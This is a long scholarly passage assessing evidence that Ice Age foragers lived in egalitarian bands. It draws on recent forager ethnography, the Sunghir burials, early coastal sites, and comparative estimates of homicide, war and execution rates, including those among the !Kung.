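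| Fisher-foragers of New Guinea | Under colonial rule the threat of war declined, and large communities split into smaller ones | More equal, if war leaders lost their role |
| Penan of Borneo | They moved around in small groups to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders | More equal, if moving stopped them from accumulating goods |
| Dobe !Kung, about 1880 to 1925 | Tswana owners lent them cattle to look after | Slightly less equal, as some men became brokers and "big men" of a sort |
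| San of western Kweneng | They came to depend on Kgalagadi wells, grain and wages | Much less equal with their neighbours |

The Penan had a reputation as exceptionally primitive hunters, but their way of life may have been a specialised trade driven by demand from China. If so, their small, mobile groups were a result of that demand rather than a relic of the Ice Age.

At Dobe, a !Kung family that borrowed cattle from a Tswana owner kept the milk and could eat any animal that died naturally, but the owner could take the herd back whenever he liked. Families could have become dependent on the owners, but they could return to hunting and gathering, and often did. Contact with outsiders seems to have changed people's politics less where they could still live without it.

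Many Mbuti depended on neighbouring farmers. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60 per cent of their calories through exchange with them. Marlowe notes that many Mbuti speak only the farmers' language and work for them in return for food. Access to farmers' crops can serve the same purpose as stored food. In the model of a Northwest Coast chief, hungry people depend on whoever controls the preserved fish, but a hungry Mbuti family could go to a village. Colin Turnbull, who studied the Mbuti in the 1950s, found them subservient in the farmers' villages and independent in the forest. Their equality in the forest may therefore have depended partly on an unequal relationship with farmers, which a Pleistocene band in the same forest could not have had.

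The Hadza are a better case. Marlowe reports that they have kept their own language and mainly barter meat and honey for iron and tobacco, and he thinks this trade has altered them surprisingly little over the past century. But they may have had access to iron for 500 years or more, and Maasai expansion reduced their numbers before the twentieth century. Nobody described the Hadza before these contacts began, so it is hard to check how much they had already changed.

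Contact with outsiders can make a forager society more equal or more hierarchical, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that all forager societies changed in the same direction before anthropologists arrived. They need evidence about each people's history.

### Tools and weapons

Marlowe sees technology as the greatest obstacle to using recent foragers as models of much earlier people. Kayaks, harpoons, fish weirs, nets and bows let people get more food from the same area. He suggests that researchers allow for this by assuming that people got food less efficiently the further back in time they lived.

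This adjustment mostly favours early equality, because people who catch less have less surplus to store or fight over. But rough parity also depends partly on weapons. A Hadza man with a bow can ambush a much stronger enemy from a distance. People with only spears or clubs would have had to come close, where strength counts for more. They could still have attacked a bully together or while he slept, so rough parity does not require bows, but a single weak man would have been less of a threat.

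### How Boehm chose his societies

For his later work on the origins of morality, Christopher Boehm wanted a sample of recent foragers who lived as much like Late Pleistocene people as possible. He started with more than 300 foraging societies that ethnographers had described. He removed hunters on horseback, peoples reshaped by the fur trade, peoples who depended on farmers, and settled foragers who stored food and had marked inequality. He called the roughly 150 that remained "Late-Pleistocene-appropriate".

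Most of these exclusions are sensible, since nobody in the Pleistocene hunted bison on horseback, supplied furs to European companies or ate a neighbour's crops. The rule about farmers is sound in principle but hard to apply strictly, because most recent African foragers have traded with farmers or herders.

Of the groups Boehm excluded, settled foragers are the ones that prompt the charge of circular reasoning. Boehm thought that an unstable climate kept Late Pleistocene people on the move, and that societies with large stores and inherited rank came late in the archaeological record. He therefore based the exclusion on claims about the past that archaeologists can check, not simply on an assumption that early humans were equal.

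Boehm's sample is circular if he excluded societies because they had chiefs, since the lack of chiefs in the rest would then only reflect his selection. If he excluded societies only because they lived in permanent villages and stored food, the rest could still have had powerful chiefs, so it would be a real discovery if most did not. This rule would also have removed some equal societies, since many settled foragers have no known inequality. Settlement, storage and rank often occur together, and Boehm's description of the excluded societies mentions all three, so his sample is weak evidence about how common equality was. It is much better evidence about how mobile foragers deal with bullies, which was closer to what he wanted to know.

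Marlowe made a cleaner selection for his 2005 survey, the largest of its kind at the time. He also dropped mounted hunters, but he excluded all foragers in cold climates as well, because modern humans had occupied very cold regions only in the last 30,000 years. Although this rule was not based on politics, it removed most complex hunter-gatherers, since most of them lived in cool places. That left 179 of the 401 societies with diet data.

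| | All foragers | Warm-climate foragers without horses |
|---|---|---|
| Median moves of camp per year | 5 | 7 |
| Median size of local group | 30 | 26 |
| Average share of fish in the diet | 31% | 22% |
| Largest local group | 275 | 250 |
| Fewest moves of camp per year | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the sample to warm-climate foragers without horses makes the typical society more mobile and less dependent on fish, and both changes favour equality. But the range hardly narrows. At least one of the remaining societies never moved camp, and at least one had local groups of about 250 people. A researcher who wants to rule out such societies in the Pleistocene needs a reason other than climate or horses.

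### Similar levelling in distant peoples

A better argument for the analogy is that peoples with very different histories keep their members equal in similar ways. Thomson and colleagues found this among the Hadza, the Mbuti and the San, and they infer from genetic and linguistic studies that the three have separate ancestry. Geneticists generally date the split between the ancestors of the San and those of most other living people to well over 100,000 years ago, although the populations have mixed since.

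Recent foragers had very different relations with farmers. Many Mbuti ate farmers' crops, the Dobe !Kung traded over long distances, and the Hadza bartered with neighbours but kept their own language. If contact with farmers were the main cause of levelling, it would be odd for such different kinds of contact to produce such similar customs.

All three peoples could have inherited levelling from common ancestors deep in the Pleistocene, but only if the custom survived unbroken for 100,000 years in three places. That is unlikely unless something in people's lives kept renewing it, because customs can change far faster than genes. When some !Kung settled down, levelling weakened within decades.

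More likely, people in similar circumstances kept arriving at the same solution by forming the kind of coalition Boehm described. The analogy would then have some force even if no custom is ancient, because Pleistocene people in the same circumstances would probably have done much the same.

But these peoples are not a random sample, and all of them had farmers or herders nearby. Australia offers a partial check because its foragers had no farming neighbours on the continent until about 1800. Many of them were mobile and owned little, yet in some regions older men jointly held authority over everyone else. So foragers without farming neighbours were not always equal, even when they had no chiefs.

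Archaeology provides only limited evidence about whether earlier foragers were egalitarian. The layers at Cho/ana contain stone tools and ostrich eggshell from top to bottom, which suggests that hunters used the waterhole in broadly similar ways for thousands of years. But the tools don't show how those hunters treated authority, because they would have left the same ones whether they obeyed orders or ridiculed them.

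### What the analogy can establish

Recent foragers are good evidence of how people without farms can live. Some have lived in camps with few or no leaders and others in villages under hereditary chiefs, which disproves any theory that foragers cannot have chiefs or that people always need them.

Comparisons between recent foragers can also show when each arrangement is likely. Levelling tends to succeed where people store little and can leave the group, inherited rank appears where a family can control a rich source of food, and temporary police appear where one person can ruin a task for everyone. These links are more useful than treating any single people as a model, because a researcher can apply them to a Pleistocene site without deciding whether its inhabitants resembled the !Kung.

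But the links are not evidence of how common each set of conditions was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people in mobile groups live as near equals, but only 20 per cent of people in settled groups do. If 5 per cent of Late Pleistocene people lived in settled groups, about 87 per cent of everyone would have been near equals. If 40 per cent did, the figure would fall to 62 per cent. More fieldwork among recent foragers could improve the estimates for each kind of group, but the share of people who lived in each has to come from Pleistocene evidence. Vivek Venkataraman, writing in The Conversation, cites the lack of early settlements, genetic signs of small populations and an unstable climate to argue that mobile, egalitarian bands were common for much of prehistory.

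## What the Pleistocene evidence shows

Some kinds of inequality leave archaeological traces, but levelling leaves almost none. A camp that mocks a boastful hunter or ignores his orders leaves the same hearths and stone tools as a camp that obeys him. An execution may leave a wounded skeleton, but so may a murder or a raid. A site with no rich graves could therefore have belonged to people who stopped anyone from dominating the group, or to people whose leaders owned no more than anyone else.

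Differences in wealth are easier to find. In *Upper Palaeolithic Mortuary Practices* (2015), d'Errico and Vanhaeren describe how to recognise them in graves from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age in Europe (about 45,000 to 12,000 years ago). Hunter-gatherers' riches tend to be rare, slow to make, beyond most people's skill or standardised enough to exchange. They should appear in only a few graves and be scarce in the rubbish of ordinary camps, because otherwise everyone may have owned some. Riches in a small child's grave point to inheritance.

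Even inherited wealth does not necessarily bring power. In his preface to Moreau's volume, Robert Kelly sees an "enormous gap between difference and inequality". Owning more than a neighbour who has enough is very different from having society's permission to enslave him. Graves can be good evidence of differences in wealth, but rarely of that kind of power.

### The burials at Sunghir

The most famous Ice Age graves are at Sunghir, on the edge of the Russian city of Vladimir, where O. N. Bader excavated from 1957 to 1977. *Diversity and differential disposal of the dead at Sunghir* (Trinkaus and Buzhilova 2018) dates the graves to about 34,000 years ago. *Ivory Bead Ornaments from the Sungir Paleolithic Site* (Khlopachev and Gavrilov 2025) gives 30,000 to 26,000 years ago, probably in radiocarbon years, which for this period are several thousand years younger than calendar dates.

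One grave held a man, and another held two boys lying head to head beside 16 mammoth ivory spears, the longest almost two and a half metres long.

| | Man, aged 35–45 | Boy, about 12 | Boy, about 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory beads | About 3,000 | About 5,000 | About 5,400 |
| Other ornaments | 12 fox teeth, 25 ivory arm bands, a stone pendant | More than 290 fox teeth, at least 8 arm bands, an animal pendant | At least 13 arm bands |
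| Other objects | Perhaps a stone point | A carved mammoth, an adult's thigh bone filled with ochre | Four ivory disks, two pierced antlers, most of the spears |
| Condition of the body | A fatal cut to the neck | Barely worn teeth, slight muscle markings, an unusual jaw | Short, bowed thigh bones |

Another adult, buried with beads, fox teeth and two antler clubs, lay above the boys. Not everyone at Sunghir received this care. Someone placed a skull beside a flat stone and a patch of ochre, and a single thigh bone from another person turned up in the settlement debris.

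*Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* cites an estimate of 10,000 hours of work for the roughly 13,400 beads alone, or about 45 minutes each. Ten people working four hours a day would have needed 250 days, but the beads need not have been made all at once. On the same estimate, the younger boy's beads took about 4,000 hours, which is a little over an hour a day for ten years. A devoted family could have done that without a chief's workforce.

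The boys' beads at Sunghir are about two-thirds the size of the adults', so people probably made them specially for children. Popular Archaeology's *Adornments told about the culture of prehistoric people* reports that some of the site's ornaments show long wear, while others look hurriedly made, as if for the funeral. The dead therefore seem to have been buried with ornaments they wore in life and others that mourners added.

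### Inherited rank, honour or unusual bodies

Randall White argued in 1999 that the differences between the Sunghir graves reflect inherited rank. According to Archaeology's *Alternative Deathstyles*, Erik Trinkaus similarly thinks the boys' grave confirms that people in this society were born into specific roles. The boys' ages are the best evidence for this, because neither was old enough to have become a great hunter or a respected elder. But a role does not necessarily carry rank, since a child might be born into a ritual duty that gave him fine clothes and no authority.

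D'Errico and Vanhaeren object that nobody had shown the grave goods were riches, because nobody had compared them with ornaments from ordinary living sites of the period. The settlement at Sunghir does not help the case for rank. Bader found clusters of ivory beads there, apparently from discarded clothing, as well as pierced fox teeth and stone pendants. If people threw away beaded clothes, beads may have been fairly common, and the boys may have stood out only in how many they had.

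*Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers* (Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues, 2017) used DNA to show that both children were male, although researchers had thought one was a girl. No two of the three, the boys and the man, were as closely related as first cousins. This counts against the idea that the graves belonged to a single ruling family. It does not rule out inherited rank, since the boys could have come from different high-ranking families and the man may have lived at another time.

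Perhaps the mourners were honouring the dead without marking any rank. Rich child burials occur elsewhere in Ice Age Eurasia:

- **Mal'ta, Siberia.** A boy of three or four had a necklace of 120 bone beads, part of an ivory headband and a carving of a flying bird, according to *The Siberian Paleolithic site of Mal'ta*.
- **Borsuka Cave, Poland, and Krems-Wachtberg, Austria.** People buried infants with ornaments.
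- **Grotta del Romito, Italy.** Recent excavations uncovered a girl of 11 or 12 with red ochre and many ornaments, from about 19,500 years ago.

French and Nowell (2022), in *Growing up Gravettian*, compared European burials of infants, children, adolescents and adults from about 35,000 to 25,000 years ago. They concluded that the burials mostly expressed social cohesion rather than distinctions between age groups. If people dressed children for burial much as they dressed adults, a richly dressed child needs less special explanation. However, the study compared age groups, not families, so it leaves open whether some families ranked above others.

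Wengrow and Graeber prefer a third explanation, that people gave elaborate burials to those who seemed strange or dangerous. Many of the richly buried dead had unusual bodies. By Trinkaus and Buzhilova's count, about a third of the well-preserved skeletons from burials of this period have marked abnormalities. An elite would be unlikely to contain so many such people by chance. Intermarriage within a small elite could have produced inherited disorders, but Sikora and colleagues found no sign of close inbreeding in the boys' DNA. Some graves also look designed to hold the dead in place, with bodies tied up, weighed down with stones or covered with mammoth shoulder blades.

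This explanation also has problems. Abnormalities are common in Pleistocene skeletons generally, including those nobody buried, so many may result from a hard life rather than from how people chose whom to bury. Preistoria in Italia's *Burials of the Grotta del Romito* describes a person with a paralysed arm who was buried without grave goods. The paralysis came from an injury, which people may have seen differently from an unusual body at birth, but the case shows that disabled people did not always receive rich burials. Wengrow and Graeber also suggest that richly buried people with ordinary skeletons may have been unusual in ways that left no trace, which could be true but makes the theory very hard to disprove.

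These explanations are compatible, since a boy with bowed legs could also have belonged to an important family that loved him. Sunghir is good evidence that people treated the dead very unequally, moderately good evidence that some children had a special status, and poor evidence that anybody gave orders. The graves also don't show that parents passed wealth to their children, since no heir could use what the mourners buried.

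### Later graves and mammoth-bone houses

The evidence for real differences in wealth is stronger towards the end of the Ice Age. At Saint-Germain-la-Rivière in south-western France, about 19,000 years ago, people buried a young woman with 71 pierced red deer teeth under a structure of stone slabs. Red deer were almost absent from the region, and the teeth may have come from northern Spain, some 300 kilometres away. In the living areas of the same site, most ornaments were made of local materials. Some were imitation teeth carved from soft stone, which suggests that not everyone could get real ones.

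A three-year-old at La Madeleine, also in south-western France, was buried with about 1,500 tiny shell beads. Chemical analysis traced most of the shells to the Atlantic coast, some 200 kilometres away. The burial dates from around 12,000 years ago, near the end of the Pleistocene. D'Errico and Vanhaeren write that these were the only two Upper Palaeolithic burials for which researchers had made the full comparison and found support for inequality. But they allow that the La Madeleine beads could mark all children as a distinct group rather than one child as an heir.

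Large buildings are weaker evidence of rank. Between about 18,000 and 12,000 years ago, people living between modern Kraków and Kyiv built round houses from mammoth bones and tusks, sometimes arranged in repeating patterns. The archaeologist Olga Soffer compared them to public works. The builders must have planned ahead and worked together, but they may not have had a leader. Humans cooperated on a large scale long before there is any sign of rank. Singh and Glowacki cite evidence of mass bison kills about 400,000 years ago, before our species existed. Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, with its carved stone pillars more than five metres high, often comes up in this debate, but people built it about 11,000 years ago, after the Pleistocene had ended.

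### Early coasts and the diverse histories model

If graves and buildings are ambiguous, we can also ask what kinds of places people lived in, as Singh and Glowacki do in their diverse histories model. They accept that many Late Pleistocene people lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands, but think that others lived in large or settled communities, some of them with inherited status. They argue that recent foragers with dense and predictable food often settled down and sometimes became unequal, and that Pleistocene people also lived in places with such food. If those people were enough like us, some of them should have built similar societies.

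There is now good evidence for the second premise. People began to rely on food from the water much earlier than anthropologists thought for most of the twentieth century. At Pinnacle Point, on the south coast of South Africa, people were systematically collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago. They also left remains of whale barnacles, which suggests they took meat from stranded whales. By about 130,000 years ago, people on the southern African coast were leaving shell middens, thick heaps of discarded shells. Between 120,000 and 55,000 years ago, people at several South African sites regularly ate adult seals.

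Singh and Glowacki map 27 sites from the Middle Stone Age, the period of African prehistory before about 40,000 years ago, where people used rich and reliable food from coasts or rivers. Four of these sites have shell middens. Inland, deposits near Lake Edward in central Africa suggest that people 60,000 to 70,000 years ago relied on aquatic food and seldom moved camp. The Nile valley in Upper Egypt had a large population until about 75,000 years ago.

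There were probably many more such sites. The sea is now about 120 metres higher than at the coldest point of the last Ice Age, and for most of the past 200,000 years it has been below its present level, so people who lived on the shore usually lived on land that is now under water. Much of the best evidence comes from caves that were near the old shoreline but high enough to escape the waves. The gaps are worse because far fewer archaeologists have worked in Africa than in Europe.

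Abundant food is evidence only that people could have formed hierarchies, not that they did. None of the 27 sites has produced clear signs of chiefs or inherited rank. The comparison of fishing peoples in western North America showed that the important thing is whether a few people can control the food. A family can guard the mouth of a salmon stream, but it would struggle to guard a long shore covered in mussels.

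Two later forager groups on the South African coast, both from the last 4,500 years, illustrate the difference. Singh and Glowacki list both as settled but code only the south coast group as unequal. That group hunted seals as well as eating other seafood, while the west coast group ate mainly shellfish. Two cases prove very little, but they show why we cannot infer from a shell midden whether its makers had chiefs. Archaeologists have so far established much more about what early coastal people ate than about how they treated one another.

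### How many people lived in rich places

Singh and Glowacki's example of 500 equal patches illustrates how many people such places might have held. Suppose each patch covers 100 square kilometres. In 499 of them, people live as sparsely as the !Kung, with 10 to 16 per patch. The last patch has 2,500 people, the same density as the most crowded foragers of New Guinea.

If the thinly populated patches have 10 people each, they hold 4,990 in total, and the rich patch has 2,500 of the 7,490 people overall, or 33 per cent. If they have 16 people each, they hold 7,984, and the rich patch's share falls to 24 per cent.

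The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as other possible numbers show:

| How common rich patches are | People in each ordinary patch | People in each rich patch | Share of everyone who lives in rich patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 2,500 | 61% |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 2,500 | 33% |
| 1 in 500 | 16 | 2,500 | 24% |
| 1 in 500 | 16 | 500 | 6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 16 | 2,500 | 3% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Modern maps are an unreliable guide to how common rich patches were, because coastlines and animal herds have changed so much. In Moreau's volume, William Davies says Ice Age Europe may have had ecological communities with no modern counterpart. How many people a rich patch could support also depended on technology. The New Guinea foragers had boats and ate fish and sago, a starch from palm trees. People without boats or nets would have caught less on the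 same coast, so 2,500 is probably too high for most of the Pleistocene.

The share also depends on how long people occupied the rich patch. If they filled it for only 500 years in every 5,000, an average share of 24 per cent during those years becomes about 2 per cent over the whole period. Some people in rich patches may also have lived without chiefs. If rich patches held 24 per cent of everyone but only half of the people in them had chiefs, 12 per cent of everyone would have lived under a chief. The example shows that hierarchy could have been common, but it is not evidence that it was.

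### The case for mostly mobile bands

Defenders of the nomadic-egalitarian model emphasise the unstable climate. Greenland ice cores record more than twenty abrupt warmings during the last glacial period, each followed by a return to cold. The people of Sunghir lived in one of the milder intervals. When the climate changed, herds moved, rivers froze or thawed and coastlines shifted. A family can pass on a fishing site only while it stays productive, and a chief's stream might have lost its fish by the time his grandson inherited it.

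Climate swings are a good reason to doubt that many hierarchies lasted for thousands of years, but not that they formed at all. A stable spell of a few centuries is long enough for several generations of chiefs. The swings were also milder in much of Africa than around the North Atlantic, and people kept gathering food on the South African coast during the coldest part of the Ice Age.

Low population is another reason to expect equality, because people with plenty of empty land nearby can leave a greedy leader. From the Sunghir genomes, Sikora and colleagues estimated an effective population size of roughly 200 to 500. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic pattern, and the real population was probably several times larger. The estimate is similar to or slightly higher than those for recent hunter-gatherers outside Africa. The genomes also suggest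 that people at Sunghir found partners through a wide network of groups, as many recent foragers do.

These results fit small, mobile bands well, but they come from one site. They also describe mating rather than politics, and nobles and commoners can marry outside their own group too. Singh and Glowacki cite other genetic research suggesting that hunter-gatherer populations today are smaller and more isolated than those of the Pleistocene. If so, estimates based on recent foragers would be too low for how many people could once gather in one place.

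The lack of clear signs of rank before about 35,000 years ago is weak evidence that chiefs were rare, because archaeologists have very few early graves to examine. Only three Middle Stone Age burial sites are known in Africa, dated to about 74,000, 68,000 and 40,000 years ago. At the oldest, Border Cave in South Africa, a child was buried with a single pierced shell. Even if one burial in ten had carried obvious signs of inherited rank, there would be a 73 per cent chance of seeing none in three burials.

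Europe has more graves, but they too start late. According to *Chronological and genetic analysis of an Upper Palaeolithic female infant burial*, burials become more visible in Eurasia mainly between about 34,000 and 24,000 years ago, with a few from as early as 39,000. The first signs of possible rank therefore appear at about the same time as the graves that could contain them. D'Errico and Vanhaeren count at least 195 Upper Palaeolithic and slightly later burials in Europe, fewer than one per century for the whole continent. Most of the dead must have been treated some other way, and those who were buried were probably not typical.

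Small, mobile groups were probably the most common arrangement for most of the Late Pleistocene, given the climate and the low population, but there is no good basis for saying that they were the only one. It is hard to tell from archaeological remains how equal these groups were.

### When levelling began

Singh and Glowacki note that estimates of how long our ancestors lived in egalitarian bands range from the last 40,000 years to several million. Boehm's "thousands of generations" would be at least 50,000 years, assuming 25 years per generation. Teasing and ostracism leave no remains, so anyone arguing for an earlier date has to find some indirect effect of levelling.

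The primatologist Richard Wrangham looks for that effect in human anatomy. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Chimpanzees often fight over small provocations. People are much less reactive, but they are very good at planning to kill, and Wrangham thinks these facts are connected.

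Wrangham argues that language let the weaker members of a group plan together how to kill a violent bully at little risk to themselves. In his view, such killings removed short-tempered men over many generations, and the species became calmer. He calls this self-domestication. Animals that people have bred for tameness often have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between males and females, and *Homo sapiens* similarly has a smaller face and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans. These changes begin to appear in fossils from about 300,000 years ago, so Wrangham dates the process to around the origin of our species.

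The argument depends on several steps, and each could be wrong. Faces may have shrunk because people cooked and cut up their food, or for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Biologists also disagree about how consistently domesticated animals share a set of traits. Even if people did become less reactive, executions may not have been the cause. Women could have preferred calmer partners, or groups could have driven out hot-tempered members instead of killing them.

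More importantly, calmer people are not necessarily more equal. Someone who controls his temper may find it easier to live under a chief. The men who planned the killings could have used the same power to dominate everyone else, as groups of older men did in parts of Australia. Wrangham's evidence is therefore better suited to dating a fall in violent outbursts than the origin of equality.

Singh and Glowacki see a problem with the idea that strict levelling is ancient. If groups had long punished dominators severely, they ask, why do people everywhere still seek to dominate? They think the desire makes more sense if some of our ancestors lived in societies that rewarded it. Their argument is reasonable but not strong, because ambition can bring advantages even in an equal camp. A respected Hadza hunter may marry a younger wife, and a man who hides his desire for power well may never provoke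 his neighbours. Natural selection could have favoured caution about when to dominate without removing the desire to do so.

Rough parity of power may be much older than social equality. Early humans who could hunt bison together could presumably also have killed a strong man together if they agreed to. There is no clear Pleistocene evidence that such men had armed guards, although guards with ordinary spears and graves would be almost impossible to recognise.

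## How violent foragers were, and what that shows about equality

Ordinary people can restrain a bully only if they are able to hurt him, so evidence about killing matters to any account of forager equality. But we can learn little about equality from a count of violent deaths unless we know who killed whom and why. Some anthropologists treat peace and equality as parts of the same ancient way of life, which makes a high rate of violence seem to count against both.

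| Kind of killing | Who kills whom | Bearing on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | One person, perhaps with a friend's help, kills another in a private quarrel | Ordinary people have deadly weapons, but the killer may be the bully |
| Feud | A victim's relatives or friends kill the killer or someone close to him | People rely on allies for protection, and no authority stops them |
| War | Members of one group jointly kill members of another | Little, unless the attackers obey a commander or take captives |
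| Execution | A group kills one of its own members, or agrees to let someone do it | The group can stop a dangerous person, which is levelling if that person was trying to dominate |

Researchers differ on which killings count as war. Suppose two brothers ambush their father's killer, who lives in a neighbouring camp. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, sort killings by motive and would probably call this personal revenge. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, uses "war" for any attack by a coalition from one group on members of another, including revenge killings.

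### The !Kung homicide rate

In 1959 Elizabeth Marshall Thomas published a book about the !Kung called *The Harmless People*. Richard Lee was inclined to believe that description when he arrived at Dobe four years later, but people kept dating events by fights and killings, so he began to ask about them. *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* (Lee 2013) lists 22 killings at Dobe and in the neighbouring Nyae Nyae area between 1920 and 1955. All 25 killers and 19 of the victims were men. The main weapon was the poisoned hunting arrow, which kills about half the people it hits even with prompt treatment.

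About 1,500 !Kung lived in the two areas, so 22 killings over the 50 years from 1920 to 1969 gives a rate of 22 ÷ (1,500 × 50), or 29 per 100,000 people a year. Lee found no killings between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s, so the rate depends on whether we include those years. He gives a slightly higher count in a later review, *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution: New light on old debates* (2018).

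| Count and period | Killings per 100,000 people a year | In a band of 25, one killing every |
|---|---|---|
| 22 killings over 50 years | 29 | 136 years |
| 22 killings over 35 years (1920–1955) | 42 | 95 years |
| 25 killings over 50 years | 33 | 120 years |

For comparison, the homicide rate in 1972 was 36.8 in Baltimore and 40.1 in Detroit. Hospitals there saved many people who would have died of the same wounds in the Kalahari, so the cities probably had more serious attacks for each death. The !Kung rate is high, but a band of 25 could easily go a lifetime without a killing.

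The rate is also unstable because killings clustered. Feuds accounted for 15 of the 22 deaths, and one series of feuds in Nyae Nyae killed nine people. Without that series, the 50-year rate would be 17.

### Executions among the !Kung

Lee describes four of the killings as executions. The most dramatic was the execution of /Twi, who had already killed two men. The community ambushed him in daylight, and he killed a third man and wounded a woman during the attack. As he lay dying, all the men shot him with poisoned arrows until "he looked like a porcupine". After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so everyone shared the responsibility.

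People killed /Twi because he was a killer, and there is no sign that he wanted to lead anyone, though his death looks very much like Boehm's weaker majority uniting against a dangerous man. Another execution ended a feud. A man walked into a killer's camp and killed an older man there, whom people blamed for starting the fight. By general agreement, the victim's supporters did not resist.

Lee's summary of the 22 cases mentions no man killed for giving orders or hoarding meat. A man who can kill without fear of punishment could presumably take whatever he likes, so stopping killers also blocks one way of gaining power. Still, the !Kung executions are better evidence that groups could kill violent men than that they killed would-be chiefs.

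Removing such men could also take years and lead to other deaths. In the 1930s a man called Gau speared someone and set off a feud. His enemies attacked him twice, and he killed one of them each time. In the second fight, the attackers killed a woman standing by and another man from Gau's group. A young man finally killed Gau by stealth in the 1940s.

/Twi and Gau each killed three men, and both were later killed. That fits rough parity, since even the most feared men were not safe. It also shows that people able to stop a dangerous man might take years to do it. Lee calls the unanimity against /Twi rare, and many more of the killings came from feuds than from a whole community acting together.

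### Why observers could miss executions

Four executions among 1,500 people over 50 years is one for every 18,750 person-years. At that rate, a band of 25 would have an execution about once every 750 years. An anthropologist who lived with one such band for two years would have about one chance in 375 of being there for one. Even someone who followed all 460 !Kung in the Dobe area for three years would have about a 7 per cent chance.

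Observers therefore depend on what people tell them, and people have reasons to keep quiet. Lee heard about the killings only after asking persistently. In four of the cases from 1946 onwards, a killer went to jail, so telling an outsider about an execution could have put the men who carried it out at risk.

Dillon (1980), in *Capital Punishment in Egalitarian Society*, called such executions an important but neglected subject. He said theorists of political evolution had made too little use of the isolated cases already on record, and tried to address this by analysing how the Meta' of precolonial Cameroon used the death penalty.

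For his later book *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm searched ethnographies of 50 mobile foraging societies and found capital punishment in about half. The victims included repeat killers and bullies, but also people accused of sorcery or breaking a taboo. He suspected that executions were more widespread and that people had hidden them from colonial officials and missionaries.

The !Kung rate makes this plausible. Suppose every society executed people as often as the !Kung did, and each society's ethnographies covered 500 people over 20 years. About 41 per cent of the societies would then have at least one execution on record, which is not far from what Boehm found. The coverage figures are invented, but the example shows that the lack of recorded executions in the other half is weak evidence that those societies never executed anyone, though it is not evidence that they did.

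The sorcery cases are hard to interpret because it is often unclear from a short ethnographic report whether the accused was a domineering man whom everyone feared or a friendless person who was easy to blame. Killing a domineering man would be levelling, but killing a friendless person would be closer to bullying by a group.

### Four estimates of lethal violence

Bowles asked whether war had killed enough people for evolution to favour those who made sacrifices for their group. He examined 34 sources and kept 23, of which 15 were archaeological and eight ethnographic. War caused an average of 14 per cent of adult deaths in each set. The ethnographic figures ranged from 4 per cent for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30 per cent for the Ache of Paraguay, and the archaeological figures from zero in Niger to 46 per cent at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley.

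These averages are weak evidence about most of the Pleistocene. Ten of the 15 archaeological cases date from the last 8,300 years, and several come from California and British Columbia, where many foragers were settled and some had chiefs.

Fry and Söderberg looked only at mobile foragers. They searched the main early ethnographies of 21 societies from the standard cross-cultural sample for every killing, and found 148 lethal events. Half came from personal quarrels, such as two men competing for a woman, and about a third from disputes between groups. Only three were executions within a group. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 69 of the events, and without them the share from disputes between groups falls to 15 per cent. Fry and Söderberg concluded that mobile foragers were not particularly warlike.

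In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), José María Gómez and colleagues estimated how often members of more than 1,000 mammal species kill their own kind, then used the mammal family tree to predict that other people would cause about 2 per cent of human deaths. Evidence from prehistoric bands and tribes gave a similar figure.

This baseline is a prediction from our relatives' behaviour, and close relatives can behave very differently. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only 1.5 to 2.5 million years ago, yet chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups and researchers have not reported such killings among bonobos. The baseline also counts murder, war and execution together, so it cannot show whether people were restraining bullies.

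Lee's review reports that Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli (2013) surveyed 2,930 skeletons from 400 sites in Europe, Asia and Africa, all from before 8000 BC. Two sites in Italy and two in Ukraine had individual skeletons with stone points embedded in them. Only Jebel Sahaba had evidence of large-scale violence, and more than 390 sites had no evidence of violence. Haas and Piscitelli concluded that war was rare before farming.

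### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each figure measures.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Killings of !Kung | People multiplied by years | 29 per 100,000 a year |
| Bowles | Deaths in war | All adult deaths | 14% |
| Fry and Söderberg | Lethal disputes between groups | All lethal events described | 34% |
| Gómez and colleagues | Deaths caused by other people, predicted from related species | All deaths | 2% |
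| Haas and Piscitelli | Sites with clear signs of violence | All sites surveyed | Under 3% |

Fry and Söderberg counted events without adjusting for each society's population or the number of years the ethnography covered. The Tiwi show how much this matters. They are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but in Bowles's data war accounts for 10 per cent of Tiwi deaths, which is below average.

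A high annual homicide rate can also be a small share of deaths if overall mortality is high. Twenty-nine killings per 100,000 people make up about 1 per cent of deaths if 3,000 of those people die each year, as in many populations without modern medicine, but about 3 per cent if only 1,000 die. Lee's review puts homicide at 1.0 to 1.6 per cent of !Kung deaths, even though the annual rate resembles that of a violent city.

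**Choice of societies.** In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles objects that leaving out settled foragers lowers the estimate of violence, because they were probably common in the Late Pleistocene and some were very warlike. Lee's review objects that Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence has declined since prehistory, counts too many societies that weren't nomadic foragers. Only five of the 27 stateless societies in one of Pinker's tables come close to being nomadic foragers. Most of the others were farmers in and around New Guinea or peoples of California and the Plains.

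An ethnographer may describe raids in detail without recording how many people died, and Fry and Söderberg's method counts no deaths from such raids. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki 2024) names six societies in their sample whose ethnographies describe war that the count misses. The Yukaghir of Siberia, for example, posted watchmen against raiders, and Andaman Islanders attacked sleeping camps at dawn. The method also misses other killings, since it found only four lethal events among the !Kung.

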